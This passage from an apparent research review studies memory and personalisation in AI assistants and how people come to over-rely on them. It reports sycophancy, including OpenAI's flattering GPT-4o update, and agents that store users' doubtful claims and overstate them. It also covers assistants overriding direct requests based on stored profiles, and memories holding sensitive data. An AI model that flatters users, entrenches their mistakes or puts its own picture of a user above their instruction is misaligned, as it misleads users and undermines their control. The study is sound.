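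The set should also include facts that the assistant has not stored. Otherwise, someone who believes the assistant remembers everything would get a perfect score. If only five of ten listed facts are stored, that person would say all ten are and score 50%, no better than guessing.

People also need to know where an assistant's belief about them came from. In a pilot study for *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), eight people used an assistant over 30 sessions and were told not to state certain facts about themselves. Whenever the assistant correctly predicted one of those facts at the end, the researchers asked the person whether they remembered stating it. Their answers could help separate what users think they have revealed from what an assistant can infer. The assistant's access to memory switched on and off in blocks of five sessions, and participants did not know when. A similar study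 could ask participants to guess whether memory was on, which would directly test for mode confusion.

Hiding the screen makes the test somewhat artificial, because a chatbot user can open the settings page. A related technique, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the display visible and measures how quickly people answer. Someone who does not remember every stored note would still score well if they could find the relevant one in a few seconds. With either technique, the questions may make people pay more attention to the assistant's memory, so researchers need a comparison group that they question only at the end.

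### Automatic, suggested or user-set changes

In *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008) tested a software toolbar that copied the buttons a person would probably need next into a separate area. Its predictions were right either 50% or 70% of the time, and it chose buttons either by a simple rule that people could learn or in a way that was hard to predict. People were more satisfied when the toolbar was more accurate and when it was more predictable, but accuracy had the larger effect on their performance and on how much they used the suggested buttons.

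So an accurate interface can be useful even when people cannot predict it. But the toolbar's wrong suggestions did very little harm, because people could see at once that the button they wanted was missing from the suggestions and find it in its usual place. Predictability probably matters more for warnings, because the bookkeeper cannot see when one is missing.

Other experiments found drawbacks to automatic changes. In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus* (2004), Findlater and McGrenere had 27 people use a fixed menu, one that the software rearranged, and one that they could rearrange themselves. The fixed menu was faster than the one the software rearranged, and most people preferred to arrange their own. Their *Beyond Performance* (2010) reported that personalised interfaces can speed up the current task but leave people less aware of features they have not used. Similarly,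 if an assistant hides its explanations from someone who never opens them, that person may forget after a few months that explanations exist.

A system can also suggest a change and let the user decide. Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2007) tested this in *Supporting Interface Customization Using a Mixed-Initiative Approach*, and people preferred getting suggestions over customising an interface without help. For the bookkeeper, the assistant might write, "You have corrected the last eight formulas I flagged. Would you like fewer warnings?" She would then know that the setting had changed and why. She could also explain that she caught those mistakes only because of the warnings.

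Suggestions interrupt people, who may accept them just to get back to work. Letting users set levels themselves avoids interruptions, but many people never change a default, and the experiment by Palod and colleagues suggested that the explanations people like may not protect them. It seems sensible for the assistant to change minor things automatically, such as the length of an answer, but to ask before reducing warnings. Warnings about serious mistakes should perhaps stay on no matter what the user chooses.

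The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI, such as systems for screening job applicants, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Most everyday uses of a chatbot are not high-risk under the Act.

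### What ChatGPT stored

Few people know exactly what an assistant has stored about them, because it stores most of it without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people, mostly in the US and Europe. Of these, 65 had memory entries, 2,050 in total, or about 32 each. 84 entries (4%) followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that", and ChatGPT created the other 96% without an explicit request.

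Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share, over 95%, among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both studies searched for words that signal a request, so they show that people rarely asked ChatGPT to save something, not that people were unaware it was saving things. ChatGPT used to display a "Memory updated" label when it saved a note, but neither study measured whether people noticed it.

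According to Dash and colleagues, 28% of the memory entries contained personal data as European privacy law defines it, and 52% described the user's state of mind, usually a wish or a goal. One recorded that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT was not supposed to save sensitive information unless asked, but 7% of the entries fell into the law's most sensitive categories, and 35% of participants had health information in memory. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

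Most entries seem faithful to the conversations. The paper's headline figure is that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. But the measure behind it is the average share of an entry's words that appear somewhere in the user's history, and an entry can reuse a person's words and still misrepresent them. A language model's judgement of each entry is more informative:

| Support for the entry in the user's history | Share of entries |
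|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

At these rates, a person with 32 entries would have about three with weak support or none. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. That guess is probably right. Some other entries looked unsupported only because the judging model could not see the uploaded file they came from. But the history in this test included earlier memories, so a mistaken entry could count as support for a later one.

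Zaman and Hoque describe a more worrying distortion: ChatGPT turned temporary symptoms into lasting diagnoses. If someone asks about a headache after a long day and the assistant stores "has migraines", later answers may assume a condition that no doctor has diagnosed. The user can correct the entry only if they know it exists.

Dash and colleagues studied the logs but did not ask participants what they thought of their entries. They also studied the older list of saved memories, not the newer summary. Evidence of how people react to seeing what a system has concluded about them has to come from other studies.

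### Seeing one's own habits

People can also be unaware of how they use an assistant. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, September 2026) describes a study in which 52 Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters saw an analysis of their own logs. The logs contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

A language model checked each message for eight roles that a user might give a chatbot. In four of them, which the researchers call oracle roles, the user asks the chatbot for an interpretation, a judgement, a decision or a personal message, as in "Am I being unreasonable for setting this boundary?" In the other four, the user asks for help working out the answer themselves, as in "What perspectives might different people have on setting this boundary?" Most messages, including factual questions, fitted none of these roles.

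Before seeing the analysis, participants ranked the roles by how often they used them. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent role, while random guessing among the eight would have given six or seven correct answers. Participants tended to underestimate their use of oracle roles. When an oracle role was among a person's three most frequent, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other roles. As a group, participants ranked asking for a decision third, though it was the most common role. They ranked asking for considerations on both sides second, though it was the second least common.

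Some of this gap may exist because participants understood the roles differently from how the model applied them. Two human annotators chose the same category as the model for 72% and 74% of a test sample, which is good for nine categories but far from perfect. However, 51 of the 52 participants accepted the analysis as accurate, and the tool showed them examples from their own messages. In written comments, 35 expressed surprise. One had not realised that they were asking the AI what to think or do in 66% of their personal questions.

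For a given person, the odds that a personal question asked for a verdict also rose by about 40% a year. If half of someone's personal questions asked for one in a given year, about 58% would the next. Verdict-seeking did not grow significantly as a share of all messages, partly because people less often asked the chatbot to write personal messages for them.

These figures do not measure reliance, because people can ask for a verdict without following it. They do show a problem for any assistant that learns preferences from its logs. When participants were asked how they would like an AI to answer personal questions, only 6 of 52 leaned towards being told what to do, while 22 leaned towards help in reaching their own conclusion and 24 wanted an equal balance. An assistant that adapted to their logs would infer that many of them wanted decisions, and would give them more decisions.

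After seeing the report, 19 people said they intended to use AI less as an oracle. Of these, 16 planned to change how they made decisions and 3 planned to change how they prompted the AI. Cheng and colleagues did not measure whether anyone followed through, and intentions stated right after an unflattering report may not last. Only 52 of the 139 people who qualified for the study completed it, so participants may have been unusually interested in their own habits.

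### Showing the assistant's picture of the user

A stored profile holds only part of what an assistant infers about a user. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of an older open model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, to detect its inferences about the user's age, gender, education and wealth. A panel beside the chat displayed these inferences as they changed, and users could correct them. The model made them during the conversation, without long-term memory, so a list of saved memories would not show them.

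In a study with 19 people, most of them students or researchers, the model's guesses about users' age, gender and education were on average 78% accurate after six turns. Eight participants were surprised that the model had such a picture of them or that it was so accurate, and five found it uncomfortable to see. Even so, participants rated their wish to see it at 6.1 out of 7.

The controls let people see how the system's guesses about them changed its answers. One participant asked for a 10-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his wealth to "low", and got an 8-day trip. In the researchers' own tests, the same setting changed the model's output from offering direct flights to Hawaii to stating that there were none. Someone who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income.

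The panel's effect on trust was less clearly good. Ten participants said they trusted the chatbot more when its profile of them was accurate. That is sensible for clothing advice, which depends on the person. But a chatbot can have a bookkeeper's age, job and education right and still be wrong about a tax rule, so an accurate profile could lead her to trust bad advice. In other cases, participants trusted the chatbot less after finding stereotyped answers, which was probably closer to calibrated trust.

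### Comparing the remedies

Current products mostly offer a memory page and notices about sources. ChatGPT's memory summary has an option called "Don't mention this again", but according to OpenAI, it only reduces future references to the information and does not delete the source. Users who choose it may wrongly believe the information is gone. Deleting the summary and turning memory off also leaves past chats in place.

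A summary is easier to read than a long list but harder to control precisely. In a forum thread, *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one ChatGPT user objected that they had used individual saved memories as settings, or a "lightweight configuration layer". This is only one person's complaint, but a list does let users check or delete each item separately.

ChatGPT can also show the sources it used below an answer, including saved memories, files and emails. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* reports that OpenAI added past chats to these sources in January 2026. Users see the sources while deciding whether to accept the answer, whereas a memory page helps only those who go looking for it. Users still cannot tell whether the answer would have been different without a given source.

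Other tools act before the assistant learns anything. *Understanding Users’ Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) tested a simulated ChatGPT with a panel that helped people remove, falsify or generalise sensitive details. It reports that the panel made people more aware of privacy and encouraged them to protect themselves. False details could do harm, though, if the assistant stores them and uses them later. Dash and colleagues built a tool that predicts what ChatGPT might store from a message and suggests a less personal wording. It would change "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" to "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, human annotators judged that at least 87% of the reworded versions got an equally useful answer.

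| Remedy | What the user learns | Best evidence so far | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory list or summary | What the assistant has saved | The logs studied by Dash and colleagues contain entries worth correcting | Users must go and look, and it may be incomplete |
| Notice when an answer uses a memory | Which memories the answer drew on | Already in ChatGPT, but without a published test of its effect on users here | Does not show whether the memory changed the answer |
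| Dashboard of the model's guesses | What the model assumes now, and its effects | 19 people wanted it, and nearly half found biased answers | May raise trust for the wrong reason |
| Report on the user's own habits | How often they ask for verdicts | 35 of 52 people were surprised, and 19 planned to change | No measure of later behaviour |
| Announced change of setting | That help or warnings have changed, and why | Giving reasons improved awareness in a nuclear control room | Interrupts the user, and the evidence is not from chatbots |

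None of these studies measured whether a remedy helps people reject wrong advice. Researchers could test this by storing a false belief in an assistant's memory, with participants' consent, and comparing how many people catch the resulting error with each remedy. The source notice seems the most promising remedy for memory-induced sycophancy. If the wrong answer about the Great Wall carried the note "based on what you told me you learned at school", the user could see that the assistant was repeating their own claim and had not confirmed it.

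## Detecting and handling change over time

A memory can be true when an assistant saves it and false by the time the assistant uses it. The bookkeeper might leave the charity, or learn enough tax law to stop needing explanations. Drift is gradual change in the user, the assistant or the way they work together that makes earlier settings or measurements wrong. It has four main sources, which leave different traces in the interaction history:

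| What changes | Example | Typical trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The user's needs or skill | The bookkeeper learns to write her own formulas | Her requests and edits change while other users' stay the same |
| The accuracy of the stored picture | She leaves the charity, but the note about it remains | She keeps correcting the same assumption or restating the same fact |
| The model | The company installs a new version | Acceptance, edits or ratings shift for many users on the same date |
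| User and assistant, in response to each other | The assistant keeps suggesting a rule, so she keeps asking for it | Agreement rises and corrections become rarer, but accuracy does not improve |

Mutual adaptation is the hardest to spot, because agreement would also rise, and corrections become rarer, if the assistant had really improved.

### Changes in the user

*CAPTURE* (2026), a benchmark with 480 invented users, includes preferences that switch abruptly, shift over three to five events, or alternate between two earlier states. Some users also hold two preferences at the same time in different areas of life. As an example of alternating preferences, a bookkeeper might want one-line answers every January, when the accounts are due, and full explanations for the rest of the year. An assistant that deleted her old preference whenever a new one appeared would have to learn both again every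 year.

A single event rarely shows which pattern applies. *Not Yet in the Profile* (2026) gives the example of a reader who gives three stars or fewer to a book in a category they usually rate highly. They may have lost interest in the category or just disliked that book. *HabitusMem* (2026) points out that a gift for a friend is weak evidence of the buyer's own taste. Waiting for more evidence prevents overreaction but leaves the assistant out of date for longer.

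Old records also lose their value at different speeds. *WASP* (2026) compared how well a model could predict people's product reviews and abstracts from samples of their earlier writing, and found that the most recent sample worked best. In one collection, the oldest sample kept about half of the most recent sample's advantage over a stranger's writing, but in the other it kept only about 7%. A single expiry period for all memories would therefore delete some too early and keep others too long.

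Changes in skill matter most for reliance, but interaction logs look much the same whether a bookkeeper has learned the material or has stopped checking the assistant's answers. A task with a known answer can distinguish the two cases.

### Outdated memories

Models can mishandle a change even when the user announces it. *When Context Changes* (2026) tested whether models could report the current value of a preference after the user had explicitly changed it. Accuracy fell from 47.1% when the preference had one earlier value to 31.7% when it had six. In the dialogues with one earlier value, models were right in 88 of 120, but in only 25 of the other 120, where the user later mentioned still thinking about the old option. A person might also wonder whether a user who said that was having second thoughts.

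Users often don't announce the change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who cycles to work and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message does not mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike. Chao and colleagues tested models on 400 such conflicts in three ways. They asked directly whether the old fact still held, made a request that wrongly assumed it did ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and made an ordinary request whose answer depended on the change, such as a commute plan for the week. The best model they evaluated got 55.2% right overall.

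Some of the conflicts are less clear than the broken leg example. In one, a user who lives in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in their boot during a spell of dry heat, and the assistant is meant to conclude that they no longer live there. But the user could be on holiday, so a sensible assistant might ask whether they have moved.

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests changes in preference that follow from life events. One of its 360 simulated users likes Socratic philosophical discussion, but prefers direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. The conversation about her new job does not mention this change. When she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, the model can consult about six months of conversation and has to choose the most suitable of five replies, one of which fits her old preference.

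The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. These scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all got wrong without the history. Outdated preferences explain only a small part of the low scores. Models were on average 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. When they were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if their errors had been spread evenly across the wrong replies.

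In a further test on 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the relevant conversations, so the models did not have to search for them. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0% and Gemini 4 Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their scores by 22 and 11 points, which shows that the models had the evidence but often failed to infer the change from it.

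A majority of the three annotators identified the new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. Their task was easier than the models' task, though, because they saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, and chose between short descriptions instead of full replies. Their result shows that the changes were usually possible to infer, but it is not a fair measure of how far models lag behind people.

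Better search is unlikely to solve this. A keyword search found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, compared with 22.1% for a random selection of the same size. A message about a new job shares few words with a question about being respected or liked.

Putting dates on memories does not guarantee that a model will use them well. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested models on conversations that resumed after a gap. Two of the models almost always knew the new date and could reason about past dates, but they still treated the old situation as current in more than 84% of cases. Only 13% of their advice was acceptable.

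An assistant should treat a major event as a reason to ask whether a person's preferences have changed, rather than as proof that they have. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six relevant preferences before and after events they had planned. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement may be noise, since people do not always give the same rating twice.

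An outdated picture of a user can even lead an assistant to override a direct request. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) uses the term "relational schema lock-in" for when an assistant puts its accumulated understanding of a user above their current instruction without permission. The assistant may object openly or complete the task in a way that changes the user's decision. If the bookkeeper asks for a blunt letter to a late payer, an assistant with a note that she avoids conflict might write a gentle one, and the log would still show the task as completed.

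### Replacing the model

A company usually replaces a model with a more accurate one, but its users may still get worse results. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe a doctor whose AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, where she no longer looks for them.

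Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right:

*C* = (cases both models get right) ÷ (cases the old model gets right)

Suppose the bookkeeper asks 100 questions and the old model gets 80 right. All 20 mistakes concern foreign currencies, so she has learned to do those calculations herself, correctly, and to accept the other answers. The company could install either of two updates, both 85% accurate:

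| | Old model | Compatible update | Incompatible update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 questions the old model got right | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Correct on the 20 currency questions | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Compatibility score | | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Wrong answers she accepts | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Correct final results | 100 | 100 | 90 |

After the incompatible update, the assistant gets five more answers right, but the user ends up with ten more wrong. Her over-reliance rises from zero to 67% (she accepts 10 of the assistant's 15 wrong answers), even though her habits have not changed.

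Bansal and colleagues found the same effect in a game where an AI labelled objects as defective or not. Players could accept the label or pay for an answer that was certain to be correct. Accepting a correct label earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16, so always accepting an AI that was right 80% of the time earned nothing on average. Players had to learn where it failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players got an AI that was 85% accurate but made new kinds of mistakes. They did worse than players whose AI stayed at 80%. An update that was also 85% accurate but made no new kinds of mistakes improved results.

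The players recovered as they learned the new pattern, but they received feedback on their performance after every round. A chatbot user without such feedback could take much longer to notice a similar change.

The researchers also trained models on real data, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. On one task, predicting deaths in hospital, the larger training set clearly improved one type of model, but the new version kept only 40% of the old one's correct answers. Developers can reduce such losses by adding a penalty during training for mistakes the old model did not make:

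*L*c = *L* + λ*D*

Here *L* is the usual penalty for errors, *D* is the extra penalty for new errors, and λ sets the weight of *D*. A moderate λ improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but a high λ could make the model noticeably less accurate.

For very accurate models, the overall score can be misleadingly high. When accuracy rises from 95% to 98%, the new model can be wrong on at most 2 of every 95 cases the old one got right, so the score cannot fall below 0.979. In the doctor's example, those errors could all involve elderly patients. Developers would need to calculate the score separately for the cases where each user has learned to trust the model.

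*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried fitting model updates to individual users. Its best method improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by 12.7% on average, with large differences between users. But the "users" in this test were categories such as husbands, wives and unmarried people, so it is unclear how well the method would work for one person. An assistant with an interaction history could do something simpler. Before switching models, it could run some of the user's past requests through the new one and check for new errors in the kinds of answers the user normally accepts without changes.

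### OpenAI's sycophantic update

An update can also change how readily a model agrees with people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the version of GPT-4o that the company released on April 24 and 25, 2025, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI could see that something was wrong by Sunday, April 27, and changed the model's hidden instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

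The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. It also reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but it had no evidence that memory increased it broadly. This is compatible with the benchmark results on memory-induced sycophancy, because the benchmarks use questions where a stored belief is likely to mislead.

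The usual checks did not stop the release. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

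People's immediate ratings of an answer can differ from what they think of it later. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated ChatGPT-style answers over two weeks and rated some again afterwards. They changed some ratings after acting on the advice or checking it elsewhere. An adaptation policy that learned only from the first ratings would not account for these changes.

Restoring an old model may not undo everything. If an assistant agreed with a user's mistaken belief during those few days and saved a note of it, that note could remain after the rollback and influence the restored model.

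### How agreement can strengthen itself

When an assistant and a user adapt to each other, each can reinforce the other's mistakes. The bookkeeper might have remarked that the small-charity rule probably covers her employer, and the assistant might have agreed and saved the note "uses the small-charity rule", leaving out her doubt. When the assistant later uses the note to apply the rule, she takes this as confirmation and starts to say as fact that the rule covers her employer, so the assistant saves it again in firmer terms.

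Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested much of this loop with two personal agents, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, which write their own notes and reusable instructions. They ran each agent with 16 models on 1,600 tasks. In a five-turn chat, a scripted user made a doubtful claim. The researchers then deleted the conversation but kept the agent's notes, and asked three neutral questions in a new chat.

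In one task, the user insists that throwing belongings away is never right and describes a method for keeping everything, called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saves this as a preference. When the user later asks for a decluttering guide for a client, without mentioning the method, the agent tells the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

Follow-up answers relied on the user's claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not. Agents may be more likely to save claims they would repeat anyway, but the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task. Newer models did better overall. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6 Sol. Across the newest models, the rate was still higher when the claim had been saved (40.8%) than when it had not (16.8%).

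In 38.8% of runs, the agent's note gave a claim more authority than the user had, and in 25.0% it omitted that the claim came from the user. Hermes-Agent saved 23% of claims phrased as personal opinions but 74% of the same claims phrased as notes the user had written. If a user became more certain of a belief and began dictating it as a note, the agent would therefore be more likely to save it.

Mao and colleagues did not test whether agreement makes real people more certain, and they followed each claim through only one later chat. Their results support the steps in which the agent stores, strengthens and reuses a belief, but not the idea that the loop gets stronger month after month.

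Agreement can also narrow what an assistant learns. *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026) points out that a system that repeatedly offers the same few options will gather evidence mostly about those options. If the assistant always offers the bookkeeper short answers, her log will show that she often accepts them, but not whether longer ones would help her catch mistakes. Occasionally offering an alternative would provide the missing evidence.

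Correcting the notes worked better than correcting the agent in conversation. The table gives the failure rates for one model, MiniMax-M3, when the later questions were on the same subject as the claim:

| Correction between the two chats | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
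| User tells the agent to treat all notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Treating every note as unverified reduced failures most, but it might also make the agent ignore helpful memories, an effect the researchers did not measure. After two requests for a correction, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes, so users should check the notes themselves.

Strongly instructing Hermes-Agent not to save such claims lowered its overall failure rate with this model from 35.3% to 29.3%. The agent saved the claim in 14.2% of runs, down from 22.8%, which alone should have reduced failures by only about 2 points. The instruction probably also made the agent more cautious about the claims it did save, since fewer of its notes overstated them.

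### Monitoring how many mistakes a user catches

One way to detect a change in reliance is to track the share of wrong answers the user catches, which is 100% minus their over-reliance.

Suppose the bookkeeper normally catches 30% of the assistant's wrong answers, but only 18 of the next 100. If nothing had changed, the standard error of the new percentage would be:

√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.046

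The fall of 0.12 is about 2.6 standard errors. If her catch rate had not changed, she would catch 18 or fewer of the 100 wrong answers only about 0.5% of the time, so the fall deserves investigation. This calculation assumes that her normal rate of 30% is well established. If that rate also came from just 100 wrong answers, its uncertainty would reduce the fall to about 2.0 standard errors.

If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, someone has to check about 1,000 answers to collect 100 wrong ones from one user's interactions, which takes 50 working days at 20 answers a day. Smaller samples reveal only large changes. With 20 wrong answers, the user would have to catch at most one for the evidence to be about as strong. A company could detect the effect of a new model sooner by pooling many users, but testing users individually produces false alarms. Among 1,000 users who had not changed,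 four or five would show a drop this large by chance.

The bookkeeper's true catch rate can fall without her becoming careless. Suppose she catches 50% of obvious mistakes and 10% of subtle ones. If half the mistakes are obvious, she catches 30% overall. A new model that makes fewer obvious mistakes, so that 80% of the remainder are subtle, would lower her rate to 18% (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%), even if she checked as carefully as before. She might still be better off, because the new model could make far fewer mistakes in total.

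Other possible causes include a busy month, harder work, hidden warnings, or a stored belief that makes the assistant's mistakes match her own. A change in how the company finds mistakes could also lower the rate, for example if a stricter auditor started to count subtle errors. The assistant's designers can compare dates, types of mistake and other users before deciding what to do:

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
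|---|---|---|
| Many users' rates fell after an update | The new model makes different mistakes | Restore warnings, tell users where the mistakes now occur, and re-test |
| The wrong answers depend on an old fact | The memory is out of date | Ask the user, then correct or expire the memory |
| The wrong answers disappear when memory is off | A stored belief is biasing the answers | Reset the notes on that subject and keep unrelated ones |
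| She misses kinds of mistakes she used to catch | She checks less, or has lost skill | Have her answer first on some tasks, then re-test |
| The rate fell only during busy weeks | High workload | Postpone less urgent checks and measure again later |

Expiry suits facts with a natural end, such as a broken leg or a planned trip, but not a food allergy. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) found that poor answers often centred on lapsed interests, such as cruise planning or Spanish practice. It suggests storing the direction of a preference, how recent it is, the evidence against it and when to stop using it. The assistant could then stop mentioning cruises but keep a record that the user once took one.

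Asking is best when a wrong guess would matter and the user can answer easily. "Do you still work for the charity?" is better than "Is your profile correct?" because the user can answer it without reading the profile. The assistant should distinguish between a user correcting a mistake and a user reporting a change. If it has noted that a bookkeeper works for a charity and she never did, it needs to review every conclusion based on that note. If she has changed jobs, the note was right for last year's accounts and the assistant may still need it for those.

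A full reset removes helpful memories along with harmful ones, so it makes most sense when errors affect many subjects or nobody can trace their source. It also leaves the user's habits unchanged. Someone who has spent months accepting the small-charity rule may tell the assistant about it again. After the reset, the designer should therefore test her on that rule and check that the note is gone.

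## Evaluating a person and an assistant over weeks and months

Monitoring can show that a user has started to miss more mistakes, but not whether she would have done better with a different assistant. To find that out, researchers have to give different assistants to comparable groups and follow them while their habits form. Most of the experiments on adapting help lasted a single session, so they could not show whether people eventually click past a prompt that made them think at first. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, argues that such results cannot support claims about the long term.

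### Why ratings and usage are not enough

Satisfaction ratings, usage figures and surveys of trust do not measure whether people follow an assistant's wrong advice. A company may still be tempted to judge its assistant by them because it already has the ratings and usage figures, and perhaps the surveys.

People can report less trust in an AI and still rely on it too much. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies. Only one of them, by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), had the AI make errors on purpose. After the errors, participants' reliance fell less than their trust ratings, and they still over-relied on the AI. A company that tracked only trust might have concluded that its users had become suitably cautious.

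Satisfaction can rise for reasons that have little to do with better help. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people who used an emotional-support chatbot with memory for 14 days. Their frequency of use stayed about the same, and their average helpfulness rating rose from 4.94 in the first week to 5.14 in the second. But their opening messages got about 3.4% shorter each day, or more than a third shorter over the two weeks. They may have learned how little they needed to tell the chatbot, or been putting in less effort.

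Heavy use is equally ambiguous. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%, while people became less confident that they could prove its answers correct on harder problems. The evidence is weak because the surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, some of whom joined or left along the way, and no control group. Participants solved 95.2% of the easiest type of problem and 47.8% of the hardest, but this gap reflects the difficulty of the problems and is not evidence that anyone's skill declined.

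Even counting right and wrong decisions can mislead if the answer key leaves something out. *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years and sometimes overrode correct plans to protect their colleagues' well-being. That would count as under-reliance, although it may have been the better decision. In *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025), Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argue that evaluations of AI for clinicians should look beyond trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, because current evaluations often fail to capture when the AI is useful. Researchers can reduce this problem by also having independent experts judge the finished work.

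### A minimum set of measures

A trial of a personalised assistant needs at least these measures:

| Measure | What to record | Why it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Share of wrong advice that people follow | It can rise along with satisfaction and use |
| Under-reliance | Share of right advice that people reject | People could avoid over-reliance by rejecting everything |
| Unaided skill | Accuracy on similar tasks without the assistant, before and after the trial | A good assistant can hide a decline |
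| Awareness | Correct answers about what the assistant has stored and which settings are on | Good results may depend on a setting that later changes |
| Time | Time per finished task, including checking and correcting | Checking may take longer than the assistant saves |
| Results for subgroups | All of the above for beginners, experts and people who over-relied at the start | An average gain can hide a loss for one group |

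Some advice is a number that people can follow partway. For these cases, Ibrahim and colleagues describe a measure called weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the assistant's answer:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If the bookkeeper estimates next month's costs at £10,000 and settles on £14,000 after the assistant suggests £15,000, the weight is 0.8. This is a sign of over-reliance only if the assistant's estimate was worse than hers.

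Participants also need a reason to reject bad advice. In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people were to earn $0.10 for each possible use they listed for a paperclip, up to 20 uses, plus $2 if every use was possible. Accepting one impossible suggestion from the AI could therefore cost them more than half of the $4 maximum.

### Whether people find out the truth

The feedback people receive can greatly change a trial's results. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with a chatbot. The researchers had the chatbot argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and always disagree with the student in the fifth. Students learned the right answer after each conversation in the first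 experiment but not in the second. The table shows how often the chatbot persuaded the student in the fifth conversation.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | With feedback (123 people) | Without feedback (128 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not reduce the chatbot's influence, although the students had some idea that it was unreliable. On a seven-point scale of how often it was wrong, they gave the always-right chatbot 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0. Researchers using only a questionnaire would therefore have found some calibration that was absent from the students' behaviour.

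The last question in these two experiments was one the student felt unsure about, and the chatbot's answer to it was right about half the time. A third experiment, with 420 people, was a stricter test because it assigned feedback at random and its last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who switched answers was over-relying. With feedback, 67% switched if the chatbot had been right four times and 21% if it had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

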